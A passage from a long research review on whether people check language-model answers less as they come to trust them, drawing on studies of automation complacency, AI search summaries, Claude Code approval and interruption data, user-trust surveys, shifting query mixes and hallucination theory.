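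When the researchers made the results worse, the students examined them more closely, so they had some sign that more care was needed. They still succeeded less often than students who saw the normal order. In terms of the missed-error formula, checking rose along with errors, but it didn't rise enough, or work well enough, to make up for them.

Google now places an AI-written summary above the links on many searches, so a user can get an answer without opening any source. The Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When a summary appeared, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits and on a source cited in the summary in 1%. When there was no summary, they clicked on a search result in 15% of visits. They stopped browsing after 26% of visits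 to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

The 1% could understate or overstate how often people check. People may check a summary without opening a source, by running another search, comparing it with the snippets on the same page or asking somebody. Those who do open a source may only want more detail. Some people may not need to check because they already know enough to recognise that the answer is right, and many searches matter too little to be worth checking.

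The summaries may not account for the whole drop in clicks from 15% to 8%. They appear more often on some kinds of search, especially longer ones and those phrased as questions, and people might click less on those anyway. Where a summary does reduce clicks, it is partly because people used to open a page to find the answer, not to check one they already had. The data do show that people very rarely use the way to check an answer that Google puts directly in front of them, but not whether the people who skipped it were the ones who had received a wrong answer.

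### What carries over to language models

People busy with other tasks pay less attention to a system that behaves consistently, and experts do too. This broad pattern probably extends to chatbots. There is no obvious reason why they would be an exception, and their fluent prose might make people even less attentive.

Some details of the experiments don't apply well to chatbots. Participants in the simulator could miss a failure because they were looking elsewhere when it happened, whereas a chatbot's answer stays on the screen and the user can check it the next day. But a trained person could see the malfunction, the gun and the tumour, while nothing in the sentence "crypto income under $3,000 doesn't have to be reported" shows that it is wrong. The illustrator would have had to open the IRS page, and the main danger was that she wouldn't. If she had, the rule there would have contradicted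 the chatbot outright, so the shifting criterion that makes radiologists miss rare tumours would have mattered much less.

The largest difference is that these systems mostly did one fixed job. The routine in the flight simulator monitored the same aircraft systems in every session, and its users couldn't ask it to do anything else. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) similarly contrasts a thermometer with a chatbot. People reading a thermometer know in advance that the output is a temperature and can compare it with an external standard. With a chatbot, they must first work out whether a passage is a fact, an inference, an opinion or a calculation, because each needs a different test.

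When a system does one fixed job, its past reliability is a fair guide to its future reliability as long as conditions don't change. But a chatbot's record on filing dates is a poor guide to how it will do on cryptocurrency. The work stayed the same in the older experiments, so they can show people checking less, but not what happens when people also move to questions the system handles worse.

The drivers came closest to that situation. Volvo meant Pilot Assist mainly for highways and similar roads in steady traffic, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere. A driver who got comfortable with it on the highway could have then used it on roads it handled badly. The study doesn't show whether anyone did, because the researchers analysed only driving on highways and similar roads.

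## Whether people check language models less as they gain experience

The researchers who lent people Volvos could see on video whether drivers grew less attentive from one fortnight to the next. Most studies of language models instead ask people how much they trust a chatbot or how often they check its answers, and many ask only once. The closest equivalent to the Volvo videos is a set of usage records from a programming tool.

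### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, offers a coding agent called Claude Code. An agent is a model with tools that let it act, for example by editing files and running programs. By default, users must approve each action before Claude Code takes it, but they can switch to automatic approval.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of experience automatically approved all of the agent's actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Judged by approvals alone, people do seem to check the agent's actions less as they gain experience.

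But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. Anthropic defines a turn as the period from when Claude starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or the user stops it. People with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced people interrupted about 9%.

The study includes two other measures of how closely people supervise Claude, one from Anthropic's staff and one from software that other companies built on Anthropic's models.

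| What Anthropic measured | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | Under 50 sessions of experience, and 750 | About 20%, and over 40% |
| Turns the user interrupted | About 10 sessions of experience, and many more | 5%, and about 9% |
| Interventions per session by Anthropic staff | August and December 2025 | 5.4, and 3.3 |
| Actions with some human involvement, in other companies' software | Simplest tasks, and complex ones | 87%, and 67% |

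Users also left Claude alone for longer in its longest turns. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, then fell slightly. The median turn hardly changed, at about 45 seconds. Because the growth was smooth, without jumps when new models came out, Anthropic suspects that heavy users' growing trust played a part, along with more ambitious tasks and product improvements.

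### Less checking, or a different kind

Anthropic thinks experienced users have changed how they supervise Claude. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude run and step in when something goes wrong.

This is plausible, partly because approving each action may not be much of a check. Someone who clicks "approve" fifty times without reading gives up no real checking by switching to automatic approval. Programmers can also read the finished code or run tests on it, which often works better for finding mistakes than judging one step at a time. Records of approvals and interruptions don't include those checks.

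A less favorable interpretation is that people have given up most of one kind of checking and added a little of another. Even experienced users interrupt only about 9% of turns, and a turn can contain many actions. A user who watches closely and sees nothing wrong also leaves the same record as one who isn't watching.

The number of interruptions also depends on how often Claude's work needs interrupting. Anthropic's staff intervened less often in December than in August, but Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same months. Staff who paid as much attention as before would still have intervened less, because less went wrong. People also interrupt Claude more on complex tasks, so if experienced users outside the company attempt more of those, their interruptions would rise even if they were no more vigilant.

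The switch to automatic approval could explain the whole rise. Suppose that people interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when approval is automatic, however experienced they are. If sessions are about the same length, increasing the share with automatic approval from 20% to 40% raises the overall interruption rate from 5% to 9%. The 1% and 21% are invented, but they illustrate how the rate could rise without experienced users being more alert than beginners on the same setting. Anthropic could test this by comparing beginners' and experienced users' interruption rates separately for sessions with and without automatic approval.

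These records can't show whether users interrupted Claude when it was making an error. A user might stop Claude because it has introduced a bug or because she has changed her mind about what she wants, or she might stop it even though it was doing the right thing. The researchers also didn't count the errors in the work that users accepted, so the share of errors that users missed could have risen or fallen as they gained experience.

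It is also unclear how much individual people changed. The comparison covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it the following February, so anyone who reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from their first week. Anthropic acknowledges that, because manual approval is the default, some of the shift may come from people adjusting the settings to suit themselves. It interprets the gradual rise in automatic approval as a sign of growing trust, but the rate would also rise gradually if lighter users dropped out along the way.

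Claude prompts some of the supervision by asking questions. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, it stopped to ask for clarification on the most complex tasks more than twice as often as people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. This could help people direct their attention by showing them where it is unsure. But Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Clarifying questions are also often about what the user wants, and answering them won't reveal a mistake that Claude confidently makes later.

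The figures from other companies' software are harder to interpret. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run). Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, but it couldn't measure users' experience in this part of the data. Claude classified the actions and couldn't see any review that happened afterwards, such as a company spending a week testing a compiler that an agent had written unattended.

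Programmers are an unusual group to generalise from, because those who stop approving each step will still learn of many mistakes when their code fails to run. The illustrator who left her cryptocurrency off her tax return got no similar signal that something was wrong.

### Trust among frequent users

Studies of chatbots in more ordinary use have mostly measured trust. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh. Those who used ChatGPT more than once a week rated their trust in it at 3.43 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.85 for those who used it less often. The link remained after the researchers controlled for students' familiarity with language models and their self-rated understanding of them.

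The survey can't show whether using ChatGPT builds trust or trust leads people to use it more. It does suggest that experience and understanding have different effects, since students who said they understood how language models work trusted ChatGPT slightly less than the others (3.06 against 3.35).

Bouyzourn and Birch also interviewed four students, two of whom described how what they found when checking ChatGPT had changed their trust in it. Tom, a computer science undergraduate, checked its output, found it "accurate or close enough" and came to trust it more, though not for important tasks. Ishaan, a postgraduate, at first trusted it to gather information, but he came to trust it less after he looked up its references and found that they didn't exist.

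Trust can rise within a single sitting. In *Authorship Drift* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026), 302 people wrote a short argumentative essay with help from a chatbot and rated their trust in the chatbot on a seven-point scale before each new prompt. Trust rose by about 0.11 points per exchange, or roughly half a point over an average session. For 76.5% of people, trust ended within a point of where it started, without large swings in between. It rose by at least two points for 15.6% and fell by that much for only 1%.

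The people whose trust rose started at 4.0 on average, while the stable group started at about 6.0, which left little room to rise. Nobody told participants during the task whether the chatbot's claims were correct, so their trust probably grew because the chatbot seemed helpful. Their confidence that they could write the essay alone fell by about as much per exchange as their trust rose. That may affect checking too, since people who doubt their own ability have less reason to overrule a chatbot. About a fifth of participants said that the constant rating distracted them or made them think harder about their choices, so the ratings may have slightly changed their behaviour.

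People can also grow more comfortable with a particular system as its behaviour becomes more predictable. Participants in *DoubleAgents* (2025), a study of an AI agent that helps organisers plan and coordinate, said this happened to them, and their ratings of how much they relied on the系统 rose from 4.90 to 5.75 out of 7. Similarly, people in the flight-simulator experiment monitored a routine less well when its reliability was constant. But in *DoubleAgents*, predictability might have been a good reason to relax, because it let people learn which jobs were safe to hand over.

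All of this evidence is consistent with the premise but doesn't test it, because a student who trusts ChatGPT more than her classmate does might still look up more of its references.

### People who became warier

Trust doesn't always grow over longer periods. *A longitudinal study on artificial intelligence adoption* surveyed the same 222 students twice about ChatGPT. Their average trust in it fell from 3.84 to 3.08, and their average use fell from 3.67 to 3.05. The students who used ChatGPT most at the start tended to use it less later, perhaps because their early enthusiasm wore off. The study dates from ChatGPT's early years, when the models made more mistakes, so students today might react differently.

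If people who lose trust in language models use them less, the frequent users in any one survey will mostly be people who kept their trust. That would produce the pattern in Edinburgh even if the average student's trust fell. The comparison of Claude Code users has the same problem, because people who were disappointed with the agent are unlikely to have reached 750 sessions.

In a larger American study, more than 1,000 people answered six rounds of questions over ten months. They became less willing to delegate tasks to AI and to disclose information to it, particularly for activities that mattered to them personally. Their willingness to delegate professional writing stayed fairly stable. An article that draws on the study, whose abstract is carried by the podcast network WRKdefined, presents this as evidence that people are calibrating their use of AI and not simply getting used to it.

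That account is second-hand and gives no figures for the size of the decline. The data appear to come from a panel run by the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM), a German research institute, because the number of rounds, the country and the sample size all match. IWM's *A longitudinal study on the perceptions and dynamics of human-AI interaction* describes a project on how trust, perceptions and willingness to engage with AI develop together. In *From Creepiness to Delegation*, a conference talk based on the panel, Ehrhardt reports 1,007 participants in the first round (late 2024) and 434 in the sixth (mid-2025).

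More than half the panel had left by the end. If the keenest AI users were the most likely to leave, average willingness would have fallen even if nobody had changed their mind. The true decline was larger than the measured one if people who had become less willing were the most likely to leave. Comparing each person's answers only with their own earlier answers would avoid the first problem but not the second.

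A decline in willingness to delegate also doesn't by itself show that people became better calibrated. That would require evidence that they delegated less where the AI did badly and kept delegating where it did well. People may have stopped using AI for personal matters because they found it creepy or worried about privacy, even if its answers were good.

People can also delegate less without checking more. Someone who stops asking a chatbot about her marriage, but accepts everything it says about spreadsheets without checking, gets fewer AI answers. That limits the harm, but the share of answers she checks may not have changed.

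In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), 114 people rated their own dependence on AI at intervals over more than a year. Their average score rose from 6.01 to 6.87, and so did their scores on the parts of the measure covering excessive use and over-reliance, while both positive and negative attitudes toward AI weakened. Perhaps people came to need AI more and think about it less as it became an ordinary part of life, which would make them less likely to check it carefully. But only 41% of participants ended with a higher dependence score than they started with.

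These results cast doubt on the assumption that trust grows automatically with use. They don't directly contradict the premise, which is about what people do as they come to trust a model. The argument may accurately describe users who have had good results and kept using the model, but apply little to other users.

### What people say about their own checking

Studies of checking usually rely on what people report about themselves. Ryser and colleagues asked the chatbot users in their survey how hallucinations had affected their trust. Nearly half (49%) said their trust hadn't changed, 20% reported a slight drop and 31% a significant one. One participant had "started to critically question things much more", which is the opposite of what we would expect if people check less as they gain experience. However, some of those who lost trust seem to have learned about hallucinations only from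 the example in the survey, and nobody knows whether they were still more careful a month later.

About a quarter of participants said they decided whether to check based on how much a mistake would matter. They tended to check answers for university or work, and to accept answers about simple facts and everyday matters. This is sensible, but it makes it harder to test whether people check less as they gain experience. Suppose a person checks 80% of important answers and 10% of everyday ones. If half her questions are important, she checks 45% of answers overall. If she later starts using the chatbot for everything and only a fifth of her questions are important, she checks 24%. Her overall rate has almost halved, even though she still checks each kind of answer at the same rate. A researcher who recorded only the overall rate could mistake the fall for growing trust.

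Self-reports also vary considerably between surveys. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 38% of participants said they always checked, and about two-thirds of participants lived in Germany. A 2025 survey by the consultancy EY, which Ryser and colleagues cite, found that only 27% of users in Germany regularly verified AI-generated content, though the share who check regularly should be at least as large as the share who always check. Ryser and colleagues recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, which may have brought in people who were more careful, or keener to seem careful.

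There is some direct evidence that people misjudge their own use of chatbots. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) analysed 140,000 prompts that 52 people had donated from their chat histories, looking for cases where they asked a chatbot to settle subjective personal questions, such as whether to quit a job. These requests had become more common over time, but participants were often unaware that they made them, and were unhappy about it once they saw the analysis. People who don't notice what they ask a chatbot to decide may also misjudge how often they check its answers.

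One small study, *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026), asked students and staff at a German university about verification three times over six months. In the first round, 11 of 21 people used AI daily, and in the third, 22 of 23 did. Participants remained confident that their solutions to maths problems were right, but on the harder problems they became less confident that they could prove it.

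Because people joined and left between rounds, some of the change may come from differences in who answered. The question was also about whether people could verify an answer, not whether they did. But if verifying starts to seem difficult or hopeless, people may skip it even when they don't especially trust the answer. Checking would then fall with experience, but for a different reason from the one in the premise.

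### The missing records

None of these studies recorded how often the same people checked a language model's answers over several months. The study of a language-model planning system found that people checked less over time, but only within one sitting. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people about hypothetical uses of AI agents. It lists as future work long-term studies of whether people keep the same limits on AI after it has succeeded or failed at something they gave it.

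*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used long chat histories to study what people used ChatGPT for and how they related to it. For the study, 300 people obtained their ChatGPT records using their rights under European data-protection law and donated 825,000 interactions. Such records could also show whether users challenge ChatGPT's answers less often over time. But they wouldn't show checks made outside the chat, such as the illustrator opening the IRS website in another tab.

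A better answer may be easiest to get in programming, where Anthropic can already link a Claude Code user's sessions. If it followed accounts from their first session and checked a sample of the accepted code for errors, it could find out whether people who stop approving each step let more mistakes through.

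## Whether people's questions become harder or more specialised

A user who checks answers as carefully as ever could still miss more errors if she starts asking questions that models more often get wrong. Trust might lead her to do that, because people mostly use a tool for jobs they think it can do, and a run of good answers can persuade them that it can do more.

Vafa and colleagues put this idea into a formula. An ordinary test of a model uses a fixed list of questions, but in everyday use people choose the questions, and their choices depend on what they believe about the model. Vafa and colleagues call the resulting mix the human deployment distribution. They write it as h(x|f), the probability that people put question x to model f. If t is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, the model's accuracy in use is

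sum over questions of h(x|f) × t(x, f(x))

Here the query mix depends on the user's opinion of the model. In the simplest case, she asks a question only if she thinks the chance of a right answer is above some threshold. Good answers raise her estimate for similar questions, so more of them pass the threshold, starting with those she doubted least.

Suppose a model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user first asks it only arithmetic questions, then some multivariable calculus, and every answer is right, so she decides that the model is good at maths. If she then divides her questions equally among the three subjects, a third of the answers will be wrong, even though the model hasn't changed.

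Questions can also change for reasons unrelated to trust. The illustrator asked about cryptocurrency because she had received some that year. The argument requires only that people's questions get harder over the same period in which they check less. But if trust isn't the cause, there is less reason to expect questions to get harder rather than easier.

### How people judge what a model can do

Vafa and colleagues studied how people generalise from one answer to another. They asked participants how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. This produced 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tasks, including school subjects, law and logic puzzles.

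Most pairs of questions picked at random didn't change anyone's mind, so the researchers focused on pairs that were likely to. They trained a small language model to predict when people would change their estimates. It predicted a change more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). This difference should slow the drift toward harder questions, provided users notice the wrong answers.

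The researchers then used these predictions to score how well people's expectations fitted eight models. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1, for a user willing to rely on any answer that is more likely right than wrong. For a user who insists on being 99% sure, it scored lowest, at 0.379, and the much smaller Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose.

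The evidence for this conclusion is fairly weak. The gap is small, and at the strictest setting the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the wrong answers, not on how many there were. If people were equally overconfident about a model that gets 20% of questions wrong and one that gets 60% wrong, the two would score about the same, but the second would mislead people far more often.

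The models are also old. GPT-4 was the strongest, and the others included GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so the ranking is weak evidence about current models. How people generalise may have changed less. However, participants judged unnamed models after seeing a single answer, and nobody recorded what they would ask over a year of use.

### Harder, more valuable, more niche or less familiar

A question can be more demanding in several ways. It can be hard, if even a skilled person would need a long time or might get it wrong. It can be valuable, if someone would pay well for the answer. It can be niche, if people have written little about the subject. Or it can be unfamiliar to the person asking, however much others have written about it. The illustrator's crypto question was new to her and more niche than her questions about filing dates. But it wasn't hard, since the answer is on the IRS website,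 and nobody would have paid much for it.

As people come to trust an AI, their questions can become harder but less specialised. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Many described giving Claude more complex tasks over time. One engineer's growing trust also led them to use it for more familiar work. At first, they had asked Claude for code in SQL, a database language they didn't know, but not in Python, which they knew. They compared the change to using Google Maps only for unknown routes, then for mostly familiar ones, and finally for the daily commute.

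Others took on unfamiliar work, such as engineers who normally build the parts of a program that users don't see and who also began building its screens and menus. Staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude wouldn't have been done otherwise. Some preferred to use Claude for work they knew well, where they could check the result. Another used it for tasks they knew little about but expected to be simple.

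Anthropic rated the complexity of the tasks its staff gave Claude Code on a five-point scale. The average rose from 3.2 in February 2025 to 3.8 in August. Growing trust, better models and changes in how teams used the tool may all have contributed.

### What long-standing Claude users ask

Outside the company, the most direct figures on user tenure come from *Learning curves*, the March edition of the Economic Index, in which Anthropic (2026) analysed Claude conversations from one week in February. A classifier estimated how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand each prompt. The estimate rose by almost one year for every year since the user had signed up. People who had joined a year earlier used 38% of their conversations for personal matters, compared with 44% for the newest users. Requests typical of long-standing users included revising manuscripts and raising money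 for a startup, while newer users were more likely to ask for haikus and sports scores.

This compares different people at one time, as the figures on automatic approval in Claude Code largely do, so it doesn't clearly support the premise. Early adopters may have been more technical from the start, and people who found Claude unhelpful have left. Suppose half of new users are programmers whose prompts take 14 years of schooling to understand, and half are casual users whose prompts take 11. The average is 12.5. If half the casual users leave within a year, the average among the remaining users rises to 13, even though nobody has changed what they ask.

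Long-standing users' conversations were also about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed than those of people who had joined within the past six months. The gap was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, and 4 points when it also accounted for the model, the type of use and the country.

Comparing people on the same task reduced long-standing users' lead from 5 points to 3, which suggests that their mix of tasks was, if anything, slightly easier for Claude. If they had been held back by choosing tasks that Claude does badly, the comparison should have widened their lead. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) quotes Peter McCrory of Anthropic as saying that Claude struggles most with the most complex tasks, but experienced users may pick demanding tasks that happen to suit it, such as coding.

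However, Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded. If it wrongly accepted the claim that crypto income under $3,000 doesn't have to be reported, it could count the illustrator's conversation as a success. So the higher success rate doesn't show that long-standing users received fewer wrong answers.

The schooling measure is also an imperfect guide to difficulty, because it is a reading level. In a later edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) found that prompts leading to recipes needed fewer than 10 years of schooling on average, and prompts leading to academic papers more than 16. This is consistent with the measure capturing difficulty, but wording affects it too. For example, "Do I have to report $2,000 in crypto?" is easy to read, whether or not a chatbot can answer it correctly.

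Prompts on Claude.ai as a whole became slightly simpler between November 2025 and February 2026. The average schooling needed to understand them fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years, and the share of personal conversations rose from 35% to 42%. More casual users were signing up, and some coding work was moving to other Anthropic products. The average prompt can therefore get simpler as newcomers join, even if long-standing users ask more complex questions than newcomers do.

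### The same people over time

Researchers have to follow individuals to separate changes in people from changes in who is using the system. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a chatbot linked to a search engine, from April to September 2024. They excluded anyone who had used it in the previous three months, so most of these users were probably new.

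Across all users, questions became more complex. Simple factual lookups fell from 62% of conversations to 49%, while more involved research rose from 13% to 19%. Most of the overall change came from new users who arrived with different habits. Individual users changed very little. Their messages became 6% to 10% more complex, measured by sentence length, which was about a third of the increase across all users. The kinds of task they attempted barely shifted.

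People also tended to narrow their use. Between the first and last quarters of the days they used Copilot, the number of different purposes and subjects in their conversations fell by roughly 10% to 30%. The heaviest users attempted more complex tasks than light users, but they had done so from early on.

This is better evidence than the Claude comparison, and it counts against the premise. But six months may be too short, and people may use today's models differently. The average might also stay the same if a third of users moved to harder questions and another third to easier ones.

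Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, found similar habits among 7,955 users of WildChat, which gave people free access to OpenAI's models in return for their chat logs. Users settled on ways of phrasing requests within a few sessions, though what they asked for stayed more varied. When they switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they started experimenting again. A new model may therefore change people's habits more than a few more months with the old one. Hicke and Tomlinson warn that WildChat contains an unusual number of heavy users.

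The available figures for ChatGPT cover how much people use it and whether they use it for work. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that groups of people who signed up at the same time became more active as the models improved and people found new uses for them. In the study behind it, messages unrelated to work grew from about half of all messages in June 2024 to 73% a year later. More than two-thirds of the growth in those messages came from existing sign-up groups. Long-standing Claude users, by contrast, had fewer personal conversations than newcomers.

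Neither pattern shows whether people's questions got harder. A tenant's question about what her town requires of landlords is both personal and niche.

In the small university panel that Hümmer and colleagues surveyed, participants shifted from using AI for first ideas and phrasing toward using it for research, regular work tasks and checking whether something was correct. That might expose them to more factual errors, since suggested phrasing is less likely to contain them than dates or citations are. But the panel's changing membership could explain some of the shift.

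*The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) argues the opposite, that people are giving AI ever simpler tasks. It contrasts the essays and code that people requested when ChatGPT launched with the two-sentence emails and one-line rephrasings requested in 2024 and 2025. These examples don't follow the same people over time, so new users could explain the difference. Still, someone who keeps a chatbot open all day may well start using it for small things that weren't worth the trouble before.

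If so, her missed-error rate could fall while her total number of missed errors rises. Suppose she goes from 100 questions a month, five of them niche, to 400, ten of them niche. If the AI gets 2% of the ordinary questions and 30% of the niche ones wrong, the share of wrong answers falls from 3.4% to 2.7%, but she gets about 11 wrong answers a month instead of three or four. If she checks the same share as before, she misses about three times as many.

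### Larger and more valuable jobs

People who use agents are handing over larger jobs. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. A classifier estimated how long each request would take an experienced person without AI. The share of individual users who sent at least one request estimated to take more than an hour rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% by May 2026. For requests of more than eight hours, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

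Some of this increase could come from people sending more requests. If 2% of requests take over an hour, someone who sends 22 a month has about a 36% chance of sending at least one, and someone who sends 60 has about a 70% chance. But the same growth in volume would have raised the share of people sending eight-hour requests from 2.1% to only about 6%, so the jobs themselves probably got larger.

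It is less clear that individual people moved to larger jobs. Johnston and colleagues didn't separate new users from long-standing ones. The number of weekly users grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026, so most people using Codex in May were probably not regular users in January. A large job also isn't necessarily specialised, since building an ordinary online shop might take a programmer several days.

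Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic compared the tasks with freelance job postings and estimated that their average value rose by 27% over those seven months. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while people did more data analysis, writing and running of software. These figures don't separate users by tenure either.

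In the same study, Claude used each transcript to rate the user's expertise in the task at hand. An experienced engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language would count as a beginner, while an accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert if she knew exactly which accounting rules the program had to follow. A session counted as a verified success only if Claude judged that the user had achieved their goal and there was firm evidence of it, such as code passing its tests. Sessions with novices reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users at intermediate level and above.

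This suggests that moving into unfamiliar work could lower a person's success rate even if the model were equally good at everything. Anthropic compared sessions with the same type of work, subject and estimated value, so the gap isn't just because novices chose different jobs. But part of the gap may come from how expertise and success were measured. Claude inferred expertise partly from whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make the user look less expert. Novices may also have run fewer tests, leaving less evidence of success. Missing evidence can't explain the whole gap, though, because it was about as wide (77% against 91% to 92%) on a looser measure that counted partial success and didn't require such evidence.

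When a session ran into trouble, novices ended up with no code and a failed task 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for others. People left with no code probably knew something had gone wrong, so many of these failures wouldn't count as missed errors. The study doesn't show whether people take on more unfamiliar tasks as they gain experience with Claude.

### How niche the questions are

The usage studies measure different things, and each measure can mislead.

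| What researchers measured | What it comes closest to | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Schooling needed to understand a prompt, on Claude.ai | Difficulty | Formal wording raises it |
| Hours a skilled person would need, on Codex | Difficulty | A long job can be routine |
| Price on a freelance market, on Claude Code | Value | Common work can be expensive |
| Expertise shown in a session, on Claude Code | Familiarity to the user | It partly depends on how the session went |
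| Purpose and subject of a conversation, on Bing Copilot | The broad mix of questions | Common and niche questions can fall into the same category |

None of them records how much people have written about the subject of a question. Researchers could estimate this by counting how often the people, places, rules or techniques in a prompt appear in a large collection of public text. They could then compare each user's early and late questions.

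Without such a count, the illustrator's move from asking about filing dates to asking about cryptocurrency would hardly show up in any of these studies, because both questions are short, plainly worded and about her own taxes, and an accountant could answer either in a few minutes.

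## Where language models make their errors

People may get more wrong answers as they shift toward harder or more niche questions, depending on which kinds of requests models get wrong. A request can also take hours of work or have an answer that changed last month. Models have improved much faster on some of these kinds of requests than on others.

### Facts that few people have written down

According to one theory, a language model can reliably state an arbitrary fact, meaning one that follows no pattern, only if its training text contained that fact. For example, a model can't work out one person's birthday from a thousand other people's.

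Predicting the error rate requires an estimate of how many of the facts people ask about are missing from the training text. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this kind of quantity from things that appear exactly once. Suppose a birdwatcher records 1,000 birds, and 200 of them are the only bird of their species on her list. The chance that the next bird belongs to a species she hasn't seen is about 20%.

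Kalai and colleagues apply this to training text. They define the singleton rate, sr, as the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. For arbitrary facts, they prove that a model fresh from its first stage of training will, with at least 99% probability, have

error rate ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it rates as likely and the share of the training distribution those statements make up. The first stage of training tends to keep δ small.

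If 20 million of 100 million birthday statements are about people whose birthday appears only once, the singleton rate is 20%. Each birthday has 364 wrong answers, so the second term subtracts about half a percentage point. The third subtracts about 1.5 points, so a well-calibrated model will get at least about 18% of birthdays wrong. With only a million statements, the third term would subtract nearly 12 points, and the guaranteed minimum would be much lower.

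These errors come from people the training text never mentions. A model could memorise the birthdays of people mentioned once, but the frequency of one-off mentions indicates how common unmentioned people are. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, states the earlier version of the result as a calibrated model hallucinating at roughly the rate at which facts absent from its training text come up.

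In the earlier version of this argument, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) found no statistical reason for the first stage of training to cause hallucinations about facts that tend to appear more than once in the training data, or about systematic matters such as arithmetic. Models can still get frequent facts wrong for other reasons, such as learning a misconception that many people repeat.

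The bound also assumes that people ask about each subject as often as the training text mentions it. Kalai and colleagues call this kind of assumption unrealistic and expect higher error rates when it fails. The same model will give more wrong answers to someone who asks about obscure people far more often than the text mentions them, and users get closer to this case as their questions become more niche.

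Experiments on early models found, as expected, more errors on obscure subjects. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues showed that models answered a question correctly more often when more of their training documents covered its subject. The same year, Mallen and colleagues found that larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on popular subjects, and that letting a model look things up helped most with obscure ones.

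### Wrong answers and "I don't know"

A model that lacks a fact can decline to answer instead of giving a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a fixed list and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know". Their bound covers models straight after the first stage of training, and further training can make models more likely to decline. The rarity of a fact therefore has more effect on whether a model lacks it than on how many wrong answers users receive.

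*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, tests how well models recall facts in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A model's net score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly minus the percentage it answers wrongly, so declining to answer neither raises nor lowers the score. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't fully correct.

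In autumn 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered about 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which means it got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and declined or partly answered the rest.

Someone who picked the more accurate of these two models and checked nothing would accept more than four times as many wrong answers to questions like these as she would with the other. She would also get more right answers and far fewer refusals. A refusal is much better for the missed-error rate than a wrong answer, because the user can see that she still needs to find the answer.

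These figures overstate the error rate on everyday questions. Artificial Analysis chose difficult questions, and for version 1.1 it removed those that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. Because the benchmark tests recall, it doesn't measure how often a chatbot that searches the web would get the same facts wrong. The best model can vary by subject. On an earlier version of the test, the top models in the six fields came from three companies.

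### Hard questions

The best-known evidence that models err more on hard questions comes from Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023, on five kinds of task: adding numbers, solving anagrams, answering questions about cities, answering science questions, and reworking information such as a schedule. They phrased each question in 15 ways and sorted about 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant, where avoidant meant that the model declined, hedged or failed to address the question.

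They rated difficulty by features such as the number of letters in an anagram or the number of carries in a sum. They then converted these to a scale from 0 to 100, based on how often people expected an average person to fail.

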